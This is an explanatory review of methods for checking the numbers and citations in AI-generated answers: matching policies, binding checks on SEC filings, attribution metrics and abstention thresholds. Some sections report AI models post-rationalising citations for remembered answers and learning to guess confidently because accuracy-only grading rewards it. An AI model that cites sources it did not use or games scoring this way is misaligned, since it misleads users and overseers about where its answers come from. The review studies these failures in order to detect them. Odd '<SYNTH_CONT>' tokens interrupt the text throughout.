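| Alias | v × s = v\* for some scale s in an approved set, such as 1,000 for "thousand" |
| Tolerance | abs(v − v\*) ≤ max(δ, ρ × abs(v\*)), and the text includes a qualifier such as "about" |

A policy lists the modes it allows, and a number passes if it meets any of them.

Exact matching rejects ordinary rounding, so it suits drug doses better than economic commentary. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave Philippine economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the verifier flagged the rounded figure.

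Matching text is stricter still, because it rejects a change of format. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) requires every number in its manuscript to appear character for character in a verified source file, and counts rounding as a failure. *VERITYGATE* similarly compares each cited number with a fixed string from the database. Across 150 answers per model, GPT-4o-mini made 388 number errors, Llama-70B made 182 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made none. These counts can include correct values in the wrong format, such as "$448,300,000" where the database supplies "$448.3 million".

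The rounding mode is flawed because it rounds the displayed number as well as the source number. Suppose true growth was 5.7%, the answer gives 6.4%, and the policy allows rounding to zero decimals. Both numbers round to 6, so the verifier marks 6.4% as verified. Two numbers that match when rounded to *d* decimals can differ by almost 10⁻ᵈ, which at zero decimals is almost a whole percentage point.

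To repair the rule, round only the source, using the number of decimals in the answer:

displayed number = round_k(v\*), where *k* is the number of decimals shown.

For a true value of 5.7, the two versions give these results.

| Displayed | Mode as printed, zero decimals | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pass | Pass |
| 5.7 | Pass | Pass |
| 5.5 | Pass | Fail |
| 6.0 | Pass | Fail |
| 6.4 | Pass | Fail |

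The program must count the decimal places in the displayed text, because converting "6.0" to a number usually discards the final zero. It also needs a rule for rounding halves. Python's built-in round function turns 2.5 into 2, while many people would write 3.

The repaired rule still needs a minimum precision. Revenue of $448.3 million is $0.4483 billion, which rounds to "$0 billion". Requiring at least two significant digits would exclude this but would also reject "6" for 5.7, so the minimum should depend on the quantity.

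The alias mode also needs a tighter condition because, as printed, it does not require the answer to include the scale word. If the record contains 448,300,000 and the approved scales include one million, a reply of "$448.3" matches even though it omits "million". The checker should read the scale from the words next to the number.

Percentages need the same care, since 1.9% and 0.019 are the same quantity. Tesseract Academy compared two files in the FinanceBench release that both give the reference answers. In 15 of 51 numerical cases the files differed by a factor of exactly 100, because one gave a percentage and the other a ratio. A checker that ignored factors of 100 would remove these disagreements, but it would also accept "190%" for 1.9%.

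The tolerance mode covers deliberate approximation. With a relative tolerance ρ of 1%, "about $450 million" matches $448.3 million, but an unqualified "$450 million" does not. The absolute tolerance δ can be too generous for small values. If δ is 0.5 percentage points and true growth was 0.3%, the answer "about −0.2%" passes even though it reports a decline.

Meng and colleagues used a wider tolerance without requiring a qualifier. Their system tags each sentence containing a number with a line of the experiment log. The checker searches that line and the three lines on either side, converts units such as milliseconds and seconds, and accepts a number within 5% of the logged value. It passed 627 of the 639 numbers in 15 papers, or 98.1%. After inspecting the 12 failures, they estimated that the true rate was about 99%. This estimate corrects only for numbers that were wrongly rejected, because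 inspecting the failures cannot reveal wrong numbers that passed.

Other results from the same work show that a 5% tolerance can miss errors. On a task that asked for the cheapest way to send data across cloud networks, the system's solution cost 618.08 and the human expert's cost 626.24, a difference of 1.3%. A paper that swapped these two results would pass a 5% check. Meng and colleagues also reran code from papers by other AI research systems and confirmed 13 cases in which the reported score did not match the rerun. In nine of them the gap was under 5%, with a consistent bias towards better scores. They caught these errors with a tighter tolerance of 1% or three standard deviations of the score between runs, whichever was larger.

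A single relative tolerance for every number also produces absurd results for dates. Five percent of 2025 is about 101, so any year from 1924 to 2126 would match.

### What the theorems guarantee

Solatorio proves several properties of Proof-Carrying Numbers. Soundness means that every number marked as verified matches some record under the policy. Completeness means that a number receives the mark whenever its tag names a real record and the values match. Under the fail-closed theorem, a number that lacks a valid tag or fails the comparison never receives the mark. The work of checking grows only in proportion to the number of figures in the answer. An optional extension adds digital signatures so that the verifier can detect altered records.

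These guarantees depend on the matching policy. Soundness requires only that the two numbers match under the declared rule, so the rounding mode can verify 6.4 against 5.7. The theorems also do not establish that the record is true or that the sentence uses it for the right company and year.

Another theorem is that loosening a policy never removes the mark from a number that already had it, provided the looser policy allows every match that the stricter one allowed. Rounding to fewer decimals does not always meet that condition. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 match at one decimal, where both round to 5.5, but not at zero decimals, where they round to 5 and 6. An application that offers "strict" and "relaxed" settings should therefore keep all the strict modes in the relaxed setting.

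### Figures that no document contains

Proof-Carrying Numbers does not mark a calculated figure as verified unless the database has a record for it, and Solatorio leaves such figures to future work.

The check caught almost nothing when Tesseract Academy excused any figure that arithmetic could rebuild from numbers in the source. Of the 638 FinanceBench answers whose figures were absent from the evidence page, the rule excused 629 (98.6%), leaving only nine flagged. Of the excused answers, 45.8% were wrong.

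Such a rule is so permissive because the numbers on a page can be combined in many ways. A page with 69 distinct numbers has 2,346 pairs. Each pair has one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients, so a single operation can produce up to 14,076 results. Allowing rounding and percentage changes makes a chance match even more likely.

The rule can allow a wrong figure even when only two numbers are available, such as revenue of $412.0 million for 2024 and $448.3 million for 2025. Dividing the $36.3 million increase by the 2024 revenue gives the correct growth rate of 8.8%. Dividing it by the 2025 revenue gives 8.1%, which is wrong, but the rule can allow it because it can also be calculated from the two numbers.

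A better rule requires the answer to state its formula and to give a source for each input. The program checks the inputs, repeats the calculation and compares the results. *Vibe-Trading* uses a rule of this kind. In pseudocode:

```
derived_rule(figure, formula, inputs, decimals):
    for each input in inputs:
        if input has no valid source: return FAIL
    values = the source values of inputs, unrounded
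    if round(formula(values), decimals) != figure: return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The program should calculate from the unrounded source values. If it first rounded revenue to $412 million and $448 million, it would get 8.7% and reject the correct 8.8%.

This rule catches arithmetic mistakes. Tesseract Academy found stated arithmetic with a wrong result in 1.4% of the FinanceBench answers, and 91% of those answers were wrong. Letting a program do the arithmetic can prevent such mistakes. With SymGen, the model can write an expression over placeholders, and a program evaluates it. On 200 school mathematics problems altered to include very large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75.0% with this method, compared with 64.0% when it reasoned step by step in ordinary text.

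An answer can state its formula and still use the wrong one. An answer that gives 8.1% and shows the increase divided by 2025 revenue has valid inputs and correct arithmetic. To reject it, the checker needs the correct growth formula in advance. If the source contained only the two revenue figures, the three approaches would compare as follows.

| Reply | Any arithmetic that fits | Stated formula and sourced inputs | Formula fixed in advance |
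|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8%, from (448.3 − 412.0) / 412.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 8.1%, from (448.3 − 412.0) / 448.3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 9.8%, from (448.3 − 412.0) / 412.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 8.8%, with no formula | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, fix the formula in advance for questions about company filings. A language model proposes which quantity the question asks for and which inputs it needs. A program then accepts a formula only from the question itself, the filing's declared sums, a registry of financial definitions, or an explicit definition in the filing's text. It takes the inputs from XBRL, a machine-readable format for company accounts, and requires the period and unit of each to match the question. The answer v passes if

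|v − f(x₁, …, xₙ)| ≤ τ,

where f is the formula, the x's are the filed values and τ is half a unit in the last reported decimal place. For a percentage with one decimal, τ is 0.05 percentage points. If the program cannot establish the formula or an input, it gives no verdict.

Hall and colleagues tested the method on six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it accepted no answer known to be wrong. The results for GPT-5.5 show a drawback of this strictness.

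| Question set | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No verdict | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted by a language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600 questions) | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 28 | 80 | 0 | 31 |

Some false fails occurred because the program set up the wrong calculation. In one case, it checked a correct answer for fiscal year 2025 against figures for 2026.

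The perfect record is less certain on the smaller set, FinanceBench, where with only 34 accepted answers the 95% confidence interval for the share that are correct runs from 89.7% to 100%. Two of the sets also favoured the method. Hall and colleagues built the XBRLFiling questions from the same kind of declared sums that the program uses as formulas, and 19 of the registry's 59 metric definitions were specific to FinanceBench. An operator in another field would have to write a new registry, and questions the registry did not cover would often receive no verdict.

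## Checking that the source supports the claim

An answer can cite a real document, copy a number from it correctly and still be wrong. Even when the number is in the source, five more conditions must hold for the claim to be true. For each condition, the table gives a claim that fails it but meets all the conditions above it. The examples use the annual report with revenue of $412.0 million for 2024 and $448.3 million for 2025.

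| Link | A claim that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The digits match the source | "Revenue was $484.3 million in 2025", with two digits swapped |
| The number refers to what the claim says | "Revenue was $412.0 million in 2025", which is the 2024 figure |
| The passage supports the whole claim | "Strong exports raised revenue to $448.3 million", when the report does not mention exports |
| The source is authoritative and current | "Revenue was $448.3 million in 2025", after an amended report has corrected the figure |
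| The source is right | "Revenue was $448.3 million in 2025", when the report contains an error that nobody has noticed |

A program can test the first link by comparing digits, but comparison with the document can't test the last link, because the document itself is wrong.

### Right number, wrong account

A number's binding is the entity, quantity, period, unit and level of aggregation it refers to. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents copy a number correctly but bind it wrongly. Its benchmark has 540 questions about a fixed collection of 2,163 documents, nearly all filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial statements are the subject of 120 questions, executives' deferred pay of 200, and Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their shareholdings, of 220.

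One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

NumTrace gives each number three verdicts. The value verdict depends on whether the digits and any arithmetic match the source. The binding verdict depends on whether the number refers to what the claim says it does. The support verdict depends on whether the cited source is a primary filing that no later filing has replaced, and whether it backs both the number and its binding. The figure of 256 shares passed on value but failed on binding and support.

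The agents made errors in all five parts of the binding. NumTrace calls the quantity the "concept" and the level of aggregation the "scope".

| Part of the binding | Error in an agent's answer |
|---|---|
| Entity and level of aggregation | One firm's 256 shares given as the Point72 group's holding |
| Quantity | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year ($4,892 million) given as all its debt due within a year ($4,955 million) |
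| Period | A Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report given as the figure for the end of the fiscal year |
| Unit | $542 in a JPMorgan pay table given as "$0.54 million" |

In October 2026 Zhu and colleagues ran three agents on all the questions. Each agent wrote search queries, extracted numbers from the passages it received, chose formulas for any calculations and wrote a short report. A program then scored every number in the report that it could match to a source or a reference answer.

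| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passed on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Passed on value, failed on binding | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| The same, as a share of claims that failed any verdict | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

Checking only the digits would therefore have missed most of the faulty claims. The size of that majority depends partly on how NumTrace divides errors between value and binding. Its value check ignores factors of 1,000, so "$0.54 million" for $542 counts as a binding error. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs also counts as a binding error. If we exclude cases where the only fault was a correctly calculated but wrong result, the shares in the last row fall to 72%, 62% and 54%.

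The agents did worst on questions about the combined holdings of a group, where binding passed for only 41.9% to 48.5% of claims, compared with 87.8% to 100% for questions about a single filer's position on the same form. Half of the 172 group claims with a correct value and a wrong binding gave one filer's own holding as the total. The rules that decide which affiliated managers count towards a group are in the form's instructions, so an agent that reads only the rows of numbers will not find them. The rates are uncertain because the questions cover only nine usable groups, and resampling those groups gives an interval of 28.6% to 68.1% for Claude.

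Some errors on Form 13F arose because the search missed passages the agent needed. In a separate test, six standard queries found all the necessary passages for 57% of questions, but for only 10% of questions about a manager's three largest positions. An agent that lacks a passage can still decline to answer. Claude and GPT declined to give about 17% to 18% of the requested values, while DeepSeek declined 3.3%, which may explain part of its higher error rate.

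### Why the verdicts have to stay paired

Let *V* be 1 if a claim passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let *B* be the same for binding. Over *N* scored claims, the rate of right numbers in the wrong account is

r = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ).

The pass rates for value and binding do not determine r. Zhu and colleagues construct two sets of 100 claims, each with pass rates of 90% on value and 90% on binding. In the first set, ten claims fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding, so r is 10%. In the second, ten claims fail on both, so r is zero. To know what a digit check lets through, an operator has to store both verdicts for each claim.

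Comparing each number with a reference answer would have caught most of these errors, but 37 of the 374 such claims with a numerical reference matched it exactly. One of the 37 answered a question about the share of pay that Apple's executives could defer in fiscal 2022. The agent copied the 50% limit from the fiscal 2024 document. The answer was right because the limit was the same in both years, but the same mistake would give a wrong answer for any year with a different limit.

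### The scorer's own errors

Zhu and colleagues inspected 224 of the failures that the first version of the NumTrace scorer had assigned to Claude and found that 172 were scoring mistakes. For example, the scorer had treated explicit refusals as missing answers. After they fixed 18 kinds of mistake, Claude's binding pass rate rose from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. In a new sample of 78 failures, only two were scoring mistakes.

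That inspection covered only failures. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims from the three agents, half of which had passed every verdict. With the sample weighted to represent all scored claims, 4.9% of the scorer's binding passes were wrong and 19.8% of its binding fails were correct claims. False passes were still more common, at about 4.4% of all claims compared with about 1.9% for false fails, because the scorer's binding pass rate was 90.6%. The analyst's labels gave a rate of 88.0%.

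The totals are close because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, but the errors were uneven across models and types of claim. In the reviewed sample, GPT's estimated binding rate fell from 94.4% under the scorer to 89.7% under the analyst, while Claude's barely changed. On group holdings, the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 claims that the scorer had passed and accepted only one of the 59 it had failed, so the agents' true performance on groups is probably even lower than the published rates. The value check was instead too strict, since 26 of the 31 claims it failed in the sample were correct.

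The analyst's labels are not fully independent either, because the analyst could see verdicts from two language models. The reference answers also depend on 216 written rules, 194 of which were the researchers' own design choices. A programmer who implemented the rules separately got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled values. This shows the code follows the rules, but other reasonable rules would have changed some reference answers.

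### Checking binding in a working system

NumTrace needs people to prepare reference bindings for each question, so it can audit a system but cannot screen answers to new questions. Two other systems from 2026 check what a number refers to without needing a reference answer.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types. For a numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and compares them with cells in the source's tables. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formula templates and repeats the calculation. A small trained model then labels the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "unverifiable". Its F1 score for detecting bad claims was 91.4 out of 100, but it caught only 71.4% of 50 false values that lay within 5% of the truth. Adding numerical thresholds raised that share to 89%, but also raised the false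 alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

VeriFin, a system from Hall and colleagues, fixes the formula for a calculation in advance and uses only filed values whose quantity, period and unit match the question. It therefore rejects the 2024 revenue as an answer about 2025, even though that figure appears in the same table. On 600 questions answered by the model Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

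The checker can also make binding errors. In one case, VeriFin treated the net value of a company's property as the gross value, subtracted depreciation that the filing had already subtracted, and rejected a correct answer.

| | FinGround | VeriFin | NumTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The claim's value, unit, period and entity with table cells | The answer with a value it works out from the filing | Each number with its source and a prepared binding |
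| Verdicts | Supported, contradicted or unverifiable | Verified, violated or no verdict | Separate verdicts on value, binding and support |
| Works on new questions | Yes | Yes, if it can establish the formula and inputs | No |

FinGround gives "$512.0 million in 2025" and "$412.0 million in 2025" the same label, "contradicted", although the first number is invented and the second comes from the wrong year. This difference matters to whoever has to fix the system, because invented numbers point to the model's writing, while a wrong year may come from the search or a misread table. When 24 financial analysts tried FinGround for four weeks, the feature they valued most was its explanation of exactly how the answer conflicted with the source.

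### When a passage supports a whole statement

Many claims contain no number, and a sentence with a correctly bound number can still go beyond its source. The usual test for such cases comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls a statement *s* attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

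The checker must first make the statement complete. For example, "It rose 8.8%" becomes "the company's revenue rose 8.8% from 2024 to 2025". The annual report supports this statement, even though 8.8% has to be calculated and never appears in the report. A test that only compared digits would reject it. That test would also accept "strong exports raised revenue to $448.3 million" because the figure matches, but the checker rejects this statement because the report doesn't support the claim about exports.

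How much inference to allow is a matter of judgement. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial systems an invented report containing the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure, one quoted the sentence around it, one rounded it, and one replied that "revenue" was $847.2 million. All four replies count as supported, but the last relies on the assumption that the user meant total revenue. Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling each statement as a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction or a deduction that needs an assumption. They have not yet tested whether annotators can apply these labels consistently.

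Two measures extend the test to a whole answer with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them as

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations.

An answer that cited every document in the collection for every sentence could have high recall, but its precision would be low. An answer with one well-cited sentence and nine uncited ones would have perfect precision but only 10% recall.

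A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. For example, an answer might say that revenue was $412.0 million in 2024 and $448.3 million in 2025, and cite each year's report for that year's figure. If each report gives only its own year's figure, both citations count and precision is 100%. If the 2025 report also gives the 2024 figure, it supports the whole sentence alone, so the 2024 citation no longer counts and precision falls to 50%, although both citations are reasonable. *ALiiCE* (2024) identified this flaw in a later benchmark, ALCE, and proposed evaluating each claim within a sentence separately. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) takes the same approach. It splits a sentence about revenue and net income in two, then checks the value, unit and scale of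 each figure.

In early 2023, human annotators checked answers from four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). These results are now mainly of historical interest.

ALCE replaced the annotators with an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), this method agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. The model could not recognise partial support, and about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant were acceptable.

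Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge scoring "citation precision" is told to accept a citation if it supports "some key points" of the statement. The sentence about strong exports would pass because the report supports the revenue figure. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, use "recall" for the share of supplied facts that a response includes. They gave models a list of facts and told them to add nothing else. On tasks where the models could choose which facts to use, none kept more than 70% of its responses free of unsupported claims. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

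### How often citations hold up

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent measurement, found that nearly a third of citations misrepresent their source. The researchers put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search, downloaded the cited pages, and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with 761,495 citing sentences. GPT-4o-mini classified 30.6% of the citations as distorting or inventing what the page said, with a range from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. The results leave out many citations because the researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses.

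Citation scores for agents that write long research reports vary with the benchmark. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark with different tasks and scoring, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. Such benchmarks do not separately test whether a cited web address exists.

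Revision can undo good citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when the agent Sonar Deep Research reflected on its draft and rewrote it, 68% of the new reports contained no citations. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims per report when it revised. A citation check on the first draft is therefore weak evidence about the citations in the final version.

Most of these figures come from language model judges, which also make mistakes. Seo and colleagues compared theirs with the majority view of three people on 200 cases for each kind of judgement. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human experts agreed with at least 87.9% of a judge's verdicts that a claim was supported or that the evidence was insufficient. Some of the errors cancelled out. In a sample of 99 claims, the judge counted 33 as supported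 and the experts counted 37. A judge this accurate can give a fair estimate of the overall rate of support. But if it is used to block individual answers, its errors no longer cancel out, because wrongly blocking one answer doesn't make up for wrongly releasing another.

### Authoritative and current sources

A statement can match its source perfectly even when the source is poor. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their test, so checking source quality needs a separate rule.

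Seo and colleagues judged source quality using a table of ten subject areas, such as medicine and law, and six types of publication, including official institutions, research papers and blogs. Specialists rated each combination from 1 to 5, and a citation fails if its combination scores 2 or less. A personal blog can therefore be an acceptable source for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. By this measure, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources.

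Citations often had a suitable source that didn't support the claim, or an unsuitable source that did. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3% of the pages it cited. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of the pages it cited but used unsuitable sources for 30.1% of its citations. If a system had checked only whether pages supported their sentences, Claude Haiku would have had the best result of the ten models.

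In a company's own collection, citing an old version of the right document is probably a more common problem. In NumTrace, one agent cited a Coca-Cola plan document that let executives defer 100% of certain pay. A later version had replaced it, and the company's filing for the year in question gave a limit of 95%.

"Use the newest version" is too simple a rule, because documents replace one another in different ways.

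| Kind of change | What the checker should use |
|---|---|
| New terms, such as a revised pay plan | The version in force on the date in question |
| A correction to a reported figure | The corrected figure, even if the company published it later |
| An amendment that adds entries | The original and the amendment together |

An amendment to Form 13F can either replace the earlier rows or add new holdings to them. A checker that always used only the latest filing would miss most of a manager's portfolio when that filing just added holdings. The operator therefore has to record when each document took effect, which document it changes, and whether it replaces that document or adds to it.

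Corrected figures also cause checking errors because the original and corrected versions both remain in the collection. They caused 31% of FinGround's false alarms. When FinGround's rewriting step finds conflicting versions, it uses the most recent filing and flags the disagreement. This is a sensible default, but a user who asks what a company originally reported needs the older figure.

Even a current official filing can contain an error, and Guo and colleagues warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with its source. On Form 13F, for example, managers had to report values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars after that. In 13 quarterly reports, share prices implied a different unit from the one the rules required, which suggests that the managers had used the wrong one. NumTrace follows the rule in these cases, so it would fail an agent that had noticed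 the mistake. An operator can sometimes check whether a source is right by comparing its figure with independent information, such as share prices, and sending it to a person if the two disagree.

### Citations added after the fact

A source can support a claim even if the model never used it. A model may state a fact learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. *Cited but Unused* (2026) defines a citation as correct if the document supports the claim, and as faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. None of the checks described so far can distinguish faithful citations from those that are only correct, because a post-rationalised citation can pass them all.

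*Cited but Unused* tests for influence by changing the evidence. For the revenue question, the tester would replace $448.3 million with, say, $463.9 million everywhere in the retrieved passages, including their titles, and ask the model again. If it now gives $463.9 million, it is using the passages. If it still gives $448.3 million, it is relying on memory. The tester discards cases in which the model gives both values or neither, and excludes any value that appears in the question. The replacement should be believable, because a model that read the altered figure and rejected it as implausible would also appear to rely on memory.

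*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. It compared an ordinary model with three search agents that others had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalised, citing sources for answers they already remembered, about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more. This is unsurprising, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read it or remembered it. The rate may be lower for a company's private documents, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

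A reader can still use a correct but unfaithful citation to confirm a figure, but the model may keep giving the remembered figure after the document changes. If revenue is corrected to $441.0 million and the model still answers $448.3 million, checking the value against the new report will usually catch the error. The check can fail if the old number appears elsewhere in the report, such as in a note explaining the correction. A model that looks for any passage containing its remembered number may cite that note, and then only a check of the binding would reveal the error.

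## The rule for answering or abstaining

The threshold rule requires a system to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, how much a correct answer helps, and what happens to the user when the system abstains.

### Deriving the threshold from the cost of an error

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it has an expected score of

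p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays exactly when

p > L / (1 + L).

If t is this break-even probability, solving for L gives L = t / (1 − t). This is the penalty a test must set to encourage answers only above probability t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
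| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed this penalty for language model tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but it should be 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.

Outside a test, the operator has to estimate the costs, and an abstention is rarely free. The general rule is to answer when

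p > cost / (cost + gain),

where the cost of a wrong answer and the gain from a correct one are both measured against abstaining. Suppose that a correct answer saves an analyst $4 of work, a wrong one causes $36 of rework, and an abstention wastes $1. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer gains $5 and a wrong one costs $35, so the threshold is 35/40, or 0.875. If the system passed every declined question to an expert at a cost of $3, the gain would be $7 and the cost $33, and the threshold would fall to 0.825. The more an abstention costs, the more willing the system should be to answer.

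One system may also need several thresholds, because the harm from an error depends on the question. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input: reject the input if its most likely class is not likely enough. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate rises with the threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82 makes a system reject another 5% of its inputs. The system had about an 81% chance of classifying each of those inputs correctly, so the change removes errors on about 0.95% of all inputs. Adding up the errors removed at each step from the threshold to 1 gives the remaining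 error rate without labeling any answers.

Both results assume the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. With a penalty of 9, an assistant's expected gain from giving an answer with an estimated 95% probability of being correct is half a point. If such answers are in fact correct 80% of the time, the assistant loses one point per answer on average.

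### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Most language model tests have no penalty for errors. With L = 0 the threshold is also 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that some guess is always better than abstaining on such tests, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because at least one possible answer must have a positive chance of earning the point and an abstention has none. They argue that developers choose data, training methods and models partly by these scores, and so keep selecting for confident guesses.

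They give two OpenAI models as an example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the results were as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

O4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the original comparison did not reflect less knowledge.

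Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a grader following the instructions could give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6. They conclude that adding separate tests for made-up answers will not change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

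Grading explains why guessing persists, but not why models produce false statements in the first place. A separate argument traces these errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn from other facts. In an idealised setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

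### Stating the rule in the prompt

The proposed remedy is an "open rubric", a test question that includes its own scoring rule. For a threshold t of 0.75, the rule can either deduct 3 points for an error or give abstaining 75% of the credit for a correct answer. These are the same rule on different scales. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and an error scores 0, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t / (1 − t).

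Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They also tested a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy with the check | Score at penalty 1, rule stated | Score with the check |
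|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated and a penalty of 1, the check raised every score. It also raised accuracy slightly when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. This is weaker evidence, because in that condition the check picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

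Stating the rule in the prompt helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 with the rule and 0.05 without it. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is limited in practice because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. An operator can add a threshold to every prompt, but this helps only if the model follows it.

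### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model that abstains more after reading the rule may be reacting to the mention of abstention and not to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects. A model can benefit from following a stated threshold only if three things are true:

- Abstaining is a reply it can give.
- It compares the threshold with a probability of being correct.
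- It has a usable estimate of that probability and acts on it.

The main experiment tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, for a total of twelve versions. One prompt contained only the rule, in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions.

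| | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

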